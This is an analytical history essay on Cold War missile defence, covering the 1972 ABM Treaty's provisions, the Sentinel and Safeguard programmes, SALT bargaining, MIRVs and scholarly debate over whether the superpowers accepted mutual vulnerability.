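Even if two well-defended countries would be safer than two vulnerable ones, they would first have to pass through a stage in which their defences could weaken a retaliatory strike but not stop a full attack. A government that saw its rival getting ahead might fear soon losing its ability to retaliate. In a crisis, it would have a reason to strike before its rival finished building its defences.

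The two sides could try to build at the same speed, and Reagan later offered to share the technology. Soviet leaders understandably did not believe him, because the United States restricted exports of much less sensitive equipment. Keeping the two systems equal would also be hard. Nobody can test a defence against a full nuclear attack, so each government would have to guess how well both systems worked. It would probably assume that its own worked badly and its enemy's worked well.

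In 1985 Paul Nitze, by then Reagan's arms control adviser, set two conditions that addressed some of these problems. A defence had to survive an attack, and it had to be "cost-effective at the margin", meaning that adding more defence had to be cheaper than adding the offensive weapons to overcome it. The second condition is essentially the cost test from the interceptor example. The administration adopted both, but the systems the programme studied in the 1980s never met them.

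Brennan would have reduced the danger by limiting offensive forces first. This is sensible, because smaller arsenals would reduce the defence each side needs and shorten the dangerous period. But the superpowers would have to agree on strict limits while they still depended on retaliation, and then let each other build defences that could make retaliation ineffective.

### The case for a limited defence

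A defence that cannot stop a full attack can still be worth having. The 200 interceptors in the example would almost certainly stop a single missile launched by accident, if several of them could reach it. In the 1960s several advocates of a "thin" missile defence wanted one to guard against accidental launches or China's first few missiles. Boylan and colleagues reported that supporters of assured destruction considered accidents too unlikely to justify the cost.

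Keith Payne, a former Pentagon official, gives a modern version of the argument in *Deterrence Via Mutual Vulnerability?* (2022). He accepts that the United States may be unable to protect its cities from a large Russian or Chinese attack, but argues that vulnerability comes in degrees and that the old debate wrongly treated it as all or nothing. He thinks Russia and China hope to keep the United States out of regional wars by threatening to use a few nuclear weapons. If American defences could stop a few, Russia and China would have to threaten a large attack, and that threat would be harder to believe because the United States would retaliate on the same scale.

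Payne therefore considers it irrelevant that Russia or China could overwhelm the defences by building more missiles. More missiles would allow a bigger attack but would not make a small one more likely to succeed. He is right that this answers the claim that limited defences are useless.

Limiting a missile defence to small attacks does not answer the fear that its interceptors would help in a first strike. Interceptors that can stop a small, deliberate attack can also stop some of the few missiles a country has left after losing most of its force. A country with a small arsenal cannot tell from the interceptors alone which use its rival intends. It can respond by building more missiles or by preparing to fire them on warning, but preparing to fire on warning would increase the risk of the accidental launch that a limited defence is supposed to stop.

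## What the ABM Treaty of 1972 prohibited, and why it was signed

In the mid-1960s the Soviet Union began to deploy interceptors around Moscow, a system Western governments called Galosh. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff and their supporters in Congress wanted a missile defence too. But McNamara advised against one in the December 1966 *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, because he expected the Soviet Union to offset it with more offensive missiles.

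President Lyndon Johnson's science advisers had reached a similar conclusion in October 1965 about a defence against Chinese missiles. According to *Missile Defense Thirty Years Ago* (Burr, 2000), they warned that such a defence would encourage the Soviet Union to build more missiles and decoys, and that allies might suspect the United States of abandoning them to build a "Fortress America". They added that the United States could always destroy China's few missiles in a preemptive attack. So even opponents of missile defence did not want every nuclear power to have a secure retaliatory force.

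### Glassboro, June 1967

Johnson put off a full deployment to see whether the Soviet Union would agree to limits. He raised the matter with the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. Benjamin Read summarised the American record of their talks in *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State*.

Kosygin said that offensive weapons, not defensive ones, caused the tension in the world. A speech in which McNamara pointed out that offensive weapons were cheaper had shocked him, and he complained of a "commercial approach" to the problem. McNamara explained that he wanted to limit both kinds. Kosygin said he could agree to consider the arms race as a whole, but two days later he said he saw little chance of progress while the Vietnam War continued and the Middle East remained unsettled.

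Kosygin may not have been speaking for a united government. In an August 1967 letter in the National Security Archive, an American reported a private conversation with a Soviet diplomat, who complained that opponents of an agreement used technical arguments that diplomats could not dispute. The American took these opponents to be the Soviet military, and gathered that there had been a long debate in Moscow. The diplomat also thought Johnson should have let McNamara talk to Kosygin alone, because the large audience had inhibited him. The lunch ended before McNamara had finished.

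### Sentinel, Safeguard and the Senate

Johnson soon decided to deploy an ABM system. *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (Spinardi, 2010) reports that he feared the Republicans would accuse him in the 1968 election of allowing an "ABM gap". China had also tested its first hydrogen bomb a week before Glassboro. In his San Francisco speech of September 1967, McNamara explained at length why a defence against the Soviet Union would be futile, then announced a "thin" defence against China, soon named Sentinel. Denis Healey, the British defence minister, privately told American officials that he did not believe the stated rationale about China and feared an arms race.

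Ten of Sentinel's fifteen planned sites were near major cities, which turned many residents against it. The interceptors carried nuclear warheads, which people feared might explode by accident, and the Federation of American Scientists warned that the bases would be "megaton magnets". Congress had spent years voting money for missile defence that McNamara did not want to spend, but now many of its members began to oppose the system.

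Nixon stopped work on Sentinel soon after taking office and replaced it in March 1969 with Safeguard. Safeguard used nearly the same equipment, but the first two of up to twelve sites would protect Minuteman missile fields in Montana and North Dakota. In *Press Conference No. 4*, Nixon said that even a much thicker system could not adequately defend American cities. He still wanted the full network to protect the population against a small Chinese attack or an accidental launch.

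Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told him that the Safeguard plan had united two groups with opposite aims. One wanted to protect missiles and thought that defending cities against the Soviet Union would provoke an arms race and make both countries less safe. The other saw Safeguard as a first step towards defending cities.

In March an aide estimated that the plan would lose in the Senate 58 to 42. Nixon lobbied hard, and on 6 August the Senate split 50 to 50 in the key vote. Vice-President Spiro Agnew broke the tie and saved the programme.

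The technical case for Safeguard was weaker than the public knew. One Army analysis estimated that the first two sites would save only 20 Minuteman missiles in an all-out Soviet attack. Each site depended on a single large radar, a serious weakness against a large attack because destroying it would leave the interceptors without radar guidance. Executives from Bell Laboratories, the main contractor, told the White House in April 1970 that the system would meet its specifications but contribute very little to its military missions.

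### The bargaining over sites

Johnson had been about to announce arms talks in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki in November 1969. By then the Soviet position on missile defences had changed. Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, said that his country had first built them on "humane" grounds but now wanted to stop a race to build them.

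The American delegation, under Gerard Smith, made a series of proposals that had little to do with what the United States was building:

| Date | Proposal | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 1970 | United States: each country may defend only its capital | Soviet delegates quickly accept, but Nixon and Kissinger later retreat from the offer |
| August 1970 | United States: no missile defences at all, together with limits on offensive weapons | Soviet delegates prefer the capital-only plan |
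| March 1971 | United States: four American sites at missile fields, and Moscow for the Soviet Union | Soviet delegates reject the plan as unequal |
| Mid-1971 | United States: three American sites to one Soviet site | Soviet delegates reject this too |
| May 1972 | Each country may defend its capital and one missile field | Both governments sign |
| July 1974 | Each country may keep only one of its two sites | Both governments sign |

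Kissinger later called the first offer a "first-class blunder". It would have let the Soviet Union keep Galosh, while the United States traded the sites it was building for a defence of Washington that the Senate would not fund. Burr thinks Kissinger had expected the Soviets to refuse.

The two governments also swapped positions on linking offence and defence. At Glassboro, Kosygin had insisted on considering them together, but in 1970 Soviet negotiators wanted a separate agreement on defences. The Americans refused to sign one without limits on offensive missiles. On 20 May 1971 the governments announced that they would pursue limits on both.

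That summer Smith tried again for a complete ban. He argued to Kissinger that American missiles surviving a Soviet first strike would reach their targets more easily if the Soviet Union had no interceptors, and that "assured destruction" would be easier to calculate. A ban would also reduce the worry that the Soviet Union might secretly upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles. The Joint Chiefs opposed a ban. Nixon told Smith on 12 August to drop it, saying it conflicted with the May announcement. He promised to take up a ban in later talks, but never did.

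### What the treaty prohibited

Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Its sixteen articles appear in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1972). The State Department (1972) explained them in a letter to Nixon the following month.

Article I prohibited a missile defence of the whole country and "a base for such a defense", which meant mainly radars. A factory can make interceptors fairly quickly, but a large radar takes years to build. A country that already had radars everywhere might therefore be able to add interceptors faster than its rival could add missiles to overcome them.

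Article III made exceptions for two areas in each country, one within 150 kilometres of the capital and another of the same size containing missile silos. Each area could have no more than 100 interceptors on 100 launchers. The two areas had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not merge into a regional defence. The article also restricted radars in both areas. Around the capital, for example, radars were allowed in no more than six complexes, each at most three kilometres across.

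With defenses this limited, a country could still retaliate after a large first strike. The United States had 1,710 missile launchers on land and at sea in 1972. If a Soviet first strike had destroyed nine-tenths of them, 171 missiles would have been left. Even if the interceptors around Moscow never missed, they could have stopped at most 100 warheads, and only those aimed at the Moscow area, leaving Leningrad and Kiev unprotected. The full twelve-site Safeguard plan, by comparison, called for about 900 interceptors.

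Protecting silos fits the theory of stability better than protecting a capital does. Defending a capital might keep alive the leaders who could order retaliation or end a war, but around Moscow it also covered several million of the people who were supposed to serve as hostages. The treaty allowed this exception mainly because the Soviet Union had already built the Galosh missile defense system there.

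Article V prohibits developing, testing or deploying missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. A country could move or hide such systems, which would make the limits in Article III hard to check, and interceptors in space could protect far more than one small area. The same article prohibits launchers that fire several interceptors at once or reload rapidly. Otherwise, 100 launchers might have fired as many interceptors as several hundred ordinary ones.

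Article VI restricted weapons and radars built for other purposes. Neither country could give its anti-aircraft missiles the ability to stop long-range missiles, or test them for that role. New early-warning radars had to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they could still detect an attack but would be much less useful for guiding interceptors to protect cities in the interior. Article IX prohibited both countries from deploying missile defences abroad or giving them to allies.

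Because nobody could be sure what future defences would look like, Article II defines a missile defence by its purpose and describes it as "currently" consisting of interceptors, launchers and radars. In a separate statement, the two delegations agreed to discuss limits on any system based on "other physical principles", such as lasers.

### Checking compliance and leaving

Under Article XII, each country checked the other's compliance using its own "national technical means". The treaty did not define these, but they included photographic satellites. Neither country was allowed to interfere with the other's means of verification or deliberately conceal things from them.

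Verifying the treaty by satellite avoided the dispute that had blocked disarmament since the Baruch Plan, because the Soviet Union did not have to admit inspectors. This was possible partly because the treaty limited large radars and fixed launch sites, which satellites can photograph during years of construction. Satellites could not have found fifty hidden bombs. Schelling had wanted each side to know more about the other's forces, and the treaty's ban on concealment gave both governments a right to look.

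Article XIII set up a Standing Consultative Commission, where the two countries could discuss suspicious activities privately. If a satellite photographed a radar that might belong to a prohibited defence, the government that built it could explain what it was for. This could keep a misunderstanding from starting a new arms build-up. The commission could not settle a dispute unless both governments agreed.

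The treaty had no end date, but Article XV allowed either country to withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. A national missile defence takes much longer than six months to build, so the other country could begin adding missiles before it lost its ability to retaliate. On 9 May 1972 the American delegation formally stated that failure to agree on fuller limits on offensive weapons within five years could be a reason to withdraw. Five years passed without such an agreement, but the United States stayed in the treaty until 2002.

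The 1974 Protocol reduced the two permitted sites to one. The Soviet Union kept the defence of Moscow, and the United States kept its site in North Dakota. Each country could, once, dismantle its site and build at the other permitted location instead. Neither gave up much, because Congress had refused to pay for a site in Washington and the Soviet Union had not started one at a missile field.

The Army declared the North Dakota site fully operational at the end of September 1975. The House of Representatives voted within days to shut it down, and the Army took it out of service in February 1976. Spinardi puts the programme's cost at more than $30 billion in 2010 dollars.

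### The Interim Agreement and the missing limit on warheads

On the same day as the treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev signed a five-year Interim Agreement on offensive missiles. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a "holding action" to allow time for further negotiations. It stopped the two countries from starting new fixed launchers for long-range missiles on land, and set ceilings for those on submarines:

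| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers before trade-ins | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers after trade-ins | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |

To reach the higher submarine ceilings, a country had to dismantle an older launcher for each new one. It could, for example, replace an old land-based missile with one at sea, a small step in the direction Schelling had recommended. The agreement also prohibited converting silos built for smaller missiles to hold heavy ones such as the Soviet SS-9, which American planners saw as a threat to Minuteman silos.

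The Interim Agreement did not limit bombers or the number of warheads on a missile. The State Department's letter noted that the United States could go on converting its launchers for Minuteman III and Poseidon missiles, both of which had MIRVs. A Minuteman III carried three warheads and a Poseidon usually about ten, so a submarine counted as having sixteen launchers could carry some 160 warheads.

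In 1970 the two governments had talked about banning MIRVs. The American proposal required inspectors on Soviet territory, which Moscow had refused for decades. The Soviet proposal would have banned production and deployment but not testing, so the Soviet Union could have kept trying to catch up. Verification was a real problem, because satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile. But the United States was also ahead, and its military did not want to give up the lead.

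The most serious gap in the agreements was the lack of limits on multiple warheads (MIRVs), because putting several warheads on each missile makes a first strike more attractive. The ABM Treaty had removed one of the main American reasons for building MIRVs, which was to get through a Soviet missile defence, but the United States kept deploying them and the Soviet Union followed. The freeze on launchers therefore did little to protect the retaliatory forces that the limits on interceptors were supposed to help.

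### Did the treaty codify mutual vulnerability?

The treaty's preamble states that nuclear war would be devastating for all mankind, and that limiting missile defences would help to curb the race in offensive weapons and reduce the risk of war. It also declares that both governments intend to work towards nuclear disarmament and general and complete disarmament. The treaty does not use the words "vulnerability", "deterrence" or "retaliation".

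An official American summary came closer to the language of mutual hostages. According to the summary, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, each country "leaves unchallenged the penetration capability" of the other's retaliatory missiles. In a statement on 9 May, the American delegation said that later talks should reduce threats to the survival of "our respective strategic retaliatory forces". The delegation was telling the Soviet Union that the United States wanted both countries to be able to strike back. Neither document was part of the treaty or bound the Soviet Union.

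The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017), which campaigns for arms control, says the treaty codified the link between offensive and defensive weapons. This is closer to the text than the broader view, often taken by advocates of missile defence such as the Heritage Foundation and the National Institute for Public Policy, that the treaty wrote mutual assured destruction into law. The treaty allowed each country to build bomb shelters, plan to evacuate its cities, and defend itself against bombers. It also did not stop either from building missiles accurate enough to destroy the other's in their silos.

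Advocates of missile defence are right that each government accepted a legal duty, with no end date, not to defend its whole population against the other's missiles. Brennan had objected to this in 1971. The treaty prohibited the most direct way of trying to end each country's exposure to attack, though it did not require either to regard that exposure as desirable.

### Why Nixon agreed

One explanation for the treaty is that the American government had accepted the theory of arms control. Gavin writes that strategic stability arguably provided the "intellectual architecture" for the 1972 agreements. Smith's case for a total ban is good evidence of this, since he wanted to make retaliation more certain. Kissinger told Nixon in March 1969 that moving towards defending cities could start a costly arms race.

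Nixon was much less convinced. He pushed for twelve sites and rejected Smith's proposed ban. In May 1969 Kissinger advised him that a ban was probably not in the American interest. When the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) criticised Safeguard the following winter, Kissinger wrote that "we must get PSAC out of strategy". In public, Nixon argued for Safeguard on grounds of power as well as safety. In April 1969 he said the United States needed it to avoid falling into a "second-class or inferior position", according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *Transcript from U.S. Embassy, Ottawa*.

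In *The Double Game*, the historian James Cameron argues that Nixon gave up missile defence because public and congressional support collapsed in 1969. John Maurer, in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022), also emphasises pressure from Congress, but he argues that Nixon and Kissinger used SALT to compete, by limiting weapons that Congress might not pay for and keeping the freedom to improve those in which the United States led. SALT's lack of a limit on MIRVs fits Maurer's account well.

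The documents strongly support this explanation. Congress would pay for only a few sites at missile fields and did not want a defence of Washington. In January 1971 Kissinger complained that the administration was building "an area defense which we can't have" and justifying a missile defence "which won't work". The White House's *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972) warned that critics would say the treaty left the country with a worthless defence of its missiles and a useless one for Washington. A president in that position had little to lose by agreeing to limits, and could get the Soviet Union to accept them too.

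Nixon later claimed he had always intended Safeguard as a bargaining chip, and Jerome Wiesner remembered Nixon saying so shortly after announcing it. Spinardi doubts that this was his only purpose. If Nixon had wanted only something to trade, he would hardly have kept pressing for the defence of the population, the part Congress liked least. More probably, he wanted a national defence against small attacks, could not get it, and traded what remained of the programme.

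But the pressure from Congress came partly from the theory. When the Senate debated Safeguard in 1969, its opponents called on outside scientists. Critics of the system included Wiesner, Kistiakowsky and Panofsky, who had helped develop or spread the case against defending cities, and many critics shared McNamara's view of how the Soviet Union would respond. Senators also worried about the cost and doubted that Safeguard would work, so nobody can say how many votes the theory changed. It seems to have influenced Nixon more through the Senate than through his own convictions.

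### Why the Soviet Union agreed

Soviet leaders had no Congress to satisfy. Time reported that when they defended their interceptors at the Glassboro summit, the foreign minister, Gromyko, gave the standard answer that his country needed them for protection. Over the next two years, Johnson and then Nixon won approval for an American system, and Soviet negotiators began asking for limits. The change suggests they feared a race with a richer country that was ahead in radar and computing.

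Semenov's statements support this. In November 1969 he called a race in missile defences a threat to "equal security", and warned that a thin defence could grow into one "facilitating a first strike". In July 1971 he objected even to the sites protecting Minuteman missiles, calling them the "nucleus of an area defense system" because they could also protect other targets deep inside the United States. Bell Laboratories had told Nixon's staff that Safeguard would achieve very little, but Semenov was worried about what the Americans might build next.

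American arms controllers had also been making his argument about a first strike, so perhaps Soviet leaders had come to believe it. But we know his words from American cables, and as a negotiator he would have told the Americans what his government wanted them to hear. A country that expected to lose an arms race would have good reason to call it destabilising, whether or not it accepted the theory. Belief in the theory and fear of losing the race are hard to separate, since the theory itself gives a country reason to fear a rival's defences.

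Soviet interest in a complete ban in 1971 would be better evidence, because a ban would have meant tearing down Galosh. When Smith raised the idea informally that July, Semenov's side clearly wanted to hear more, though in the formal talks it kept to its proposal to allow defenses only around capitals. Kissinger seems to have doubted that Moscow was serious, because the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had not mentioned a ban in their private talks. Nixon rejected the idea, so Soviet interest in it was never tested.

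The Soviet Union also had a reason to keep Galosh that was unrelated to the United States. According to the White House briefing notes, the system gave Moscow some protection against the much smaller nuclear forces of China, Britain and France. Soviet leaders may have accepted that American missiles would always get through, but they had not accepted the same vulnerability to these three countries.

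## Whether the two governments accepted their vulnerability

The ABM Treaty committed both governments to leaving their cities open to each other's missiles, but it did not make them content with this. After 1972 both bought a great many weapons that could destroy the other side's missiles, which they would have had little reason to do if they wanted to preserve mutual vulnerability.

### More warheads and better aim

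In 1972 the United States had about 5,700 warheads on its long-range missiles and bombers, and the Soviet Union had about 2,500. By the mid-1980s the United States had about 11,000 and the Soviet Union between 9,000 and 10,000. Most of the growth came from MIRVs, which the Interim Agreement did not limit.

More warheads did not always mean a greater threat to missiles. The small warheads on an American Poseidon missile could destroy cities and airfields but were poor weapons against silos. The Soviet SS-18 was much more worrying. The Soviet Union deployed 308 of these heavy missiles, which could carry ten warheads each, or about 3,000 in total. That was nearly three for each of America's 1,054 land-based launchers.

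Better accuracy mattered even more. The distance at which a warhead can destroy a silo grows only with the cube root of its explosive power, so halving the typical miss is worth as much as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius within which half the warheads fall. If that radius equals the distance at which the warhead can destroy the silo, the silo has an even chance of surviving, as in Schelling's missile duel. Halving the radius cuts that chance from 0.5 to 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Both countries improved their accuracy by at least this much over the next two decades.

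Gavin lists the main weapons the United States bought after 1972, including the MX (a land-based missile with ten warheads), the Trident D-5 submarine missile, the Pershing II, cruise missiles and the B-1 bomber. He argues that the two governments accepted limits on the number of weapons and then began a race to build better ones, which cost more and was arguably more dangerous. The D-5, which entered service in 1990, could destroy missile silos from a submarine, as Schelling had feared.

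The MX was a particularly odd purchase if the goal was stability. The Carter administration wanted to shuttle 200 of them among 4,600 shelters so that Soviet planners could not tell which shelters to attack. Reagan dropped the plan. In 1983 a presidential commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired general, recommended putting 100 MX missiles in ordinary Minuteman silos, where the SS-18s could reach them. The commission was not especially worried about this because it thought enough bombers and submarines would survive an attack. It also recommended a small missile with one warhead, which would have been a much less tempting target. Congress paid for 50 MX missiles, and the United States never deployed the small one.

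The limits on missile defence held up better. In 1983 American intelligence found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It faced across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory, although the treaty required such radars to be on the border and face outwards. Until 1989 Moscow insisted that the radar was for tracking spacecraft. That year the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it broke the treaty. The Reagan administration announced in 1985 that the treaty allowed it to test space-based defences that used new technology. Several of the American negotiators rejected this reading, and Congress would not pay for such tests. Still, neither government built a national missile defence while the treaty lasted.

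### Limited strikes and deep shelters

American war plans also moved away from assured destruction. In January 1974 Nixon signed National Security Decision Memorandum 242, directing the military to prepare limited nuclear attacks as alternatives to an all-out one. A limited attack would at first spare the Soviet leadership and the major cities, so Soviet leaders would still have something to lose and could order their forces to stop. This approach partly relied on hostages, because sparing the cities would give Soviet leaders a reason for restraint. But it also assumed that a government could fight a nuclear war and then end it, which McNamara's standard did not require.

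The military never properly carried out the order restricting attacks on cities. The political scientist Scott Sagan recounts this in *Book Review Roundtable*, a debate introduced by Mahnken about Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), a history of American nuclear policy in the 1970s. The officers who drew up the war plan kept civilian officials from seeing how they chose targets. In the 1980s, General Lee Butler and Franklin Miller, a Pentagon official, discovered that the planners had defined "city" so that if a president ordered an attack that spared cities, it would still obliterate all of them.

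In July 1980 Carter signed Presidential Directive 59, which went further than Nixon's order. It called for forces that could fight a prolonged nuclear war and attack the Soviet leadership and its command posts, so that no Soviet leader could expect to gain more than he lost. Harold Brown, by then defense secretary, said publicly that he had no illusions about keeping a nuclear war under close control. According to the historian Janne Nolan, whom Jasen Castillo quotes in the roundtable, the Joint Chiefs complained that they lacked the forces for "these even more elaborate civilian fantasies".

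Soviet leaders, meanwhile, planned to evacuate cities and built deep shelters for thousands of party officials. According to a 1975 American intelligence estimate, which Green quotes, they probably expected civil defence to preserve "a political and economic cadre" and help the country survive as a nation. American officials feared that leaders who expected this might think they could win a nuclear war.

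The shelters for officials are weak evidence that either government refused to accept its vulnerability. A government might well put its officials in bunkers because it thinks it cannot save the cities above them. Bunkers also help a country retaliate, since someone has to survive to give the order.

### What the archives show

Green set out to explain why two countries that could already destroy each other went on competing. He concluded from declassified documents that presidents and their civilian advisers wanted the competition, and that officers attached to the old all-out war plan often slowed them down. This is nearly the opposite of the explanation given by believers in mutual assured destruction, who usually say that the armed services and their friends in industry and Congress pushed presidents into buying weapons they did not need. The historian Jayita Sarkar thought Green had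 paid too little attention to arms manufacturers. Green replied that he had looked for signs of their influence and found few.

Green gives several reasons why sensible leaders might have wanted to compete. They could not be sure their own forces would always be able to survive an attack, because small technical changes, such as a quieter submarine, could alter the outcome of a war. They also could not be sure Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war would ruin both sides. In a place like Berlin, each government could believe it was defending what was rightfully its own, so neither could count on the other to give way.

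A leader who wrongly expects to win a nuclear war will stand firm in a crisis and may get what he wants, because an opponent who knows that nobody can win has good reason to back down. Each government therefore has a reason to act as though it thinks it could win, and to worry that its enemy really believes it could.

Green and Austin Long made a related argument about Moscow in "The MAD Who Wasn't There" (2017). They found that Soviet leaders doubted their ability to retaliate because American forces were getting better at finding and destroying Soviet weapons. Consistent with this account, the Soviet Union in the 1980s put missiles on trucks and trains and installed Perimeter, a system that could transmit launch orders even if an attack had destroyed the leadership in Moscow.

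These findings undermine the claim that the two governments were comfortable as each other's hostages. But mutual vulnerability involves two beliefs, that the enemy can destroy us and that we can destroy the enemy, and the Soviet fears that Green and Long describe concern only the second. A government that fears losing its missiles in a surprise attack still believes that its own cities are exposed. The Soviet Union put missiles on trucks and trains and built Perimeter so that it could still retaliate, and the mobile missiles fit Schelling's case for retaliatory forces that can survive a first strike.

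Sagan similarly argued that American efforts to hunt Soviet submarines, which looked destabilising, may have made a surprise attack harder. By threatening to sink the submarines, the US Navy drove many back to protected waters near home. Their missiles took longer to reach American bomber bases from there, which gave the United States more warning time. Green accepted that this could happen but noted that the older Soviet submarines never stopped patrolling off the American coast.

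Sagan and Green disagree more seriously about what the documents can prove. Sagan objects that the leading theorists of mutual assured destruction were giving advice, and openly admitted that the government ignored it. He thinks a better test would be whether weapons aimed at Soviet missiles made an accidental war more likely. Green answers that such advice is also a prediction, because it implies that nobody could have a rational reason to act differently, and he believes he has found several such reasons.

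Green is right that the theory was a poor guide to what governments would do, but his evidence does not show that they acted wisely. A president could have understandable reasons for buying the MX missile and still leave both countries in more danger.

The reviewers also differ over how close the United States came to escaping its vulnerability. Castillo had been taught that nuclear stalemate was almost impossible to overturn, but the book left him somewhat uneasily persuaded that the United States might have limited the damage to itself considerably, though it would still have suffered terribly. He also saw that this ability could make a crisis more dangerous by restoring some advantage to striking first. Green himself thinks the United States came close to escaping but never did.

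### Was there an arms race?

McNamara had warned in 1967 that each superpower built weapons in response to the other's and tended to overreact, because cautious planners prepared for the worst. If he was right, an agreement that calmed these fears should have slowed the buildup.

Wohlstetter checked the American half of this claim in "Is There a Strategic Arms Race?" (*Foreign Policy*, 1974). He compared the forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers that defense secretaries had given Congress since the early 1960s with what the Soviet Union later deployed. Of 51 forecasts, 42 were too low even at the top of their range. The United States did not appear to be in a frantic race, since its inflation-adjusted spending on long-range nuclear forces had fallen steeply over the same years, as had the total explosive power of its weapons.

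Gavin cites a later and much larger study that supports the same view. The historian Ernest May and two colleagues completed this secret history for the Pentagon in 1981, using documents that were still classified. It largely ruled out arms racing as an explanation for either side's forces.

Wohlstetter's choice of period helped his case. He began after the United States had ordered a large missile force, partly because of the exaggerated forecasts of the late 1950s. The Soviet build-up that American officials then failed to foresee may have been a delayed response to that force. A CIA review in 1989 found that estimates made between 1974 and 1986 had again been too high, regularly overstating how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its forces.

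In some cases one weapon clearly prompted another. The United States, for example, developed MIRVs partly to get past Soviet interceptors. The evidence fits specific reactions like this better than a general spiral.

The agreements also did not bring lasting good relations. Gavin points out that détente, the easing of tension they were supposed to secure, began to decline soon after the two governments signed them. The agreements energized critics on the right in the United States. In the Soviet Union, generals who disliked the ABM Treaty pressed Brezhnev to deploy the SS-20, a medium-range missile aimed at Western Europe.

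The SS-20 was mobile and therefore hard to destroy, a quality American negotiators had described as a virtue. As the historian Susan Colbourn observes, Soviet officials could present the missile as perfectly consistent with arms control. But West Europeans feared that an American president would not risk New York to answer an attack on Hamburg, and the NATO allies responded with Pershing II and cruise missiles. Gavin argues that a missile can satisfy the theory of stability and still cause a political disaster, though he does not blame stability for the crisis that followed.

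### Schelling and Jervis defend the theory

Sagan quotes Jervis's reply to this kind of evidence: "MAD is a fact, not a policy." On this view, cities remained exposed whatever their governments planned, and leaders knew it.

Rough arithmetic supports him. If an American first strike in the mid-1980s had somehow destroyed 95 percent of 9,500 Soviet warheads, about 475 would have been left. McNamara had estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill 30 percent of the Soviet population, and the United States was almost as vulnerable. Most Soviet warheads were smaller than one megaton, and an attack on Soviet command posts might have prevented the launch of some. Even so, any president would have had to expect at least tens of millions of American deaths.

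This explains well why leaders with aggressive war plans behaved cautiously, but not why they spent so much on the plans. Jervis thought the spending was unnecessary because the risk of escalation was enough to protect Western Europe. Green's officials were less confident because of their allies, as Gavin explains. West German leaders had no nuclear weapons of their own and wanted proof that the United States would use American ones on their behalf, preferably outside West German territory.

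Schelling offered a different defence in "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?", published in *Foreign Affairs* at the end of 1985. He thought the theory had worked well until 1972, when it reached its high point in the ABM Treaty, and that governments had then stopped following it. Afterwards, negotiators concentrated on the number of weapons and hardly asked whether the weapons could survive an attack or invited one. Governments also kept doubtful programmes going to have something to trade.

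On this view, the theory still stands as advice, but governments had not followed it. Its supporters may be partly responsible. Jervis conceded in 1991 that the early writers on arms control had rarely said outright that the United States would be safer if Soviet missiles were hard to destroy. This followed from their argument, but it was hard to tell Congress.

In June 1990 the two governments finally came close to saying that they accepted their vulnerability. In a joint statement in Washington, President George H. W. Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, promised to seek agreements that would remove incentives for a first strike by putting fewer warheads on each missile and favouring weapons that could survive an attack. They also wanted a suitable balance between offence and defence. Most of the statement was consistent with Schelling's thinking in 1960.

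The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which the two presidents signed in 1991, halved the number of Soviet heavy missiles. START II, which Bush and the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, signed in January 1993, would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles, the most dangerous feature of the forces built since 1972. The ban would have eliminated both the SS-18 and the MX.

Jervis thought political changes inside the Soviet Union had done more for arms control than new technology or clever theories. The timing supports his view, since the two governments accepted the theory of mutual vulnerability most fully when they had the least reason to fear each other.

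### After the ABM Treaty

In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave six months' notice that the United States would leave the ABM Treaty. He argued that it prevented the country from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states with a few missiles, such as North Korea. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, ending the treaty's limits on missile defence. The next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never come into force.

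The United States has since deployed 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, most in Alaska and the rest in California. That is fewer than half the number the treaty would have allowed, but they cover the whole country. If it takes four interceptors to be reasonably sure of stopping a warhead, 44 could stop eleven. They would be no use against a full Russian attack, and American governments have usually said that they rely on retaliation to prevent one.

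Russian leaders have nevertheless cited American defences to justify several new weapons. In a speech in March 2018, President Vladimir Putin presented them as a reply to the American withdrawal from the treaty. They included a manoeuvring glider called Avangard, a nuclear-powered cruise missile called Burevestnik, and a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, which avoids missile defences by staying under water.

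Like Semenov in 1971, Russian planners have worried less about the existing American system than about what it might become. Russia's older missiles could already overwhelm 44 interceptors, so Putin may have been using them as an excuse. But Soviet engineers began work on a glider of this kind in the 1980s, when they expected Reagan's programme to produce a much larger defence.

China had stronger grounds for concern. For decades it kept only a few missiles that could reach the United States, and Gavin notes that until recently it seemed fairly relaxed about having a far smaller arsenal than its rivals. For a country with so few missiles, a few dozen interceptors could matter a great deal after an American first strike. China has now built hundreds of new silos. *The 700 Club* (Lewis 2026) reports that it has more than 600 warheads and is on course to have over 1,000 by 2030. The Chinese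 government has not explained the build-up, and it may want more than a secure means of retaliation.

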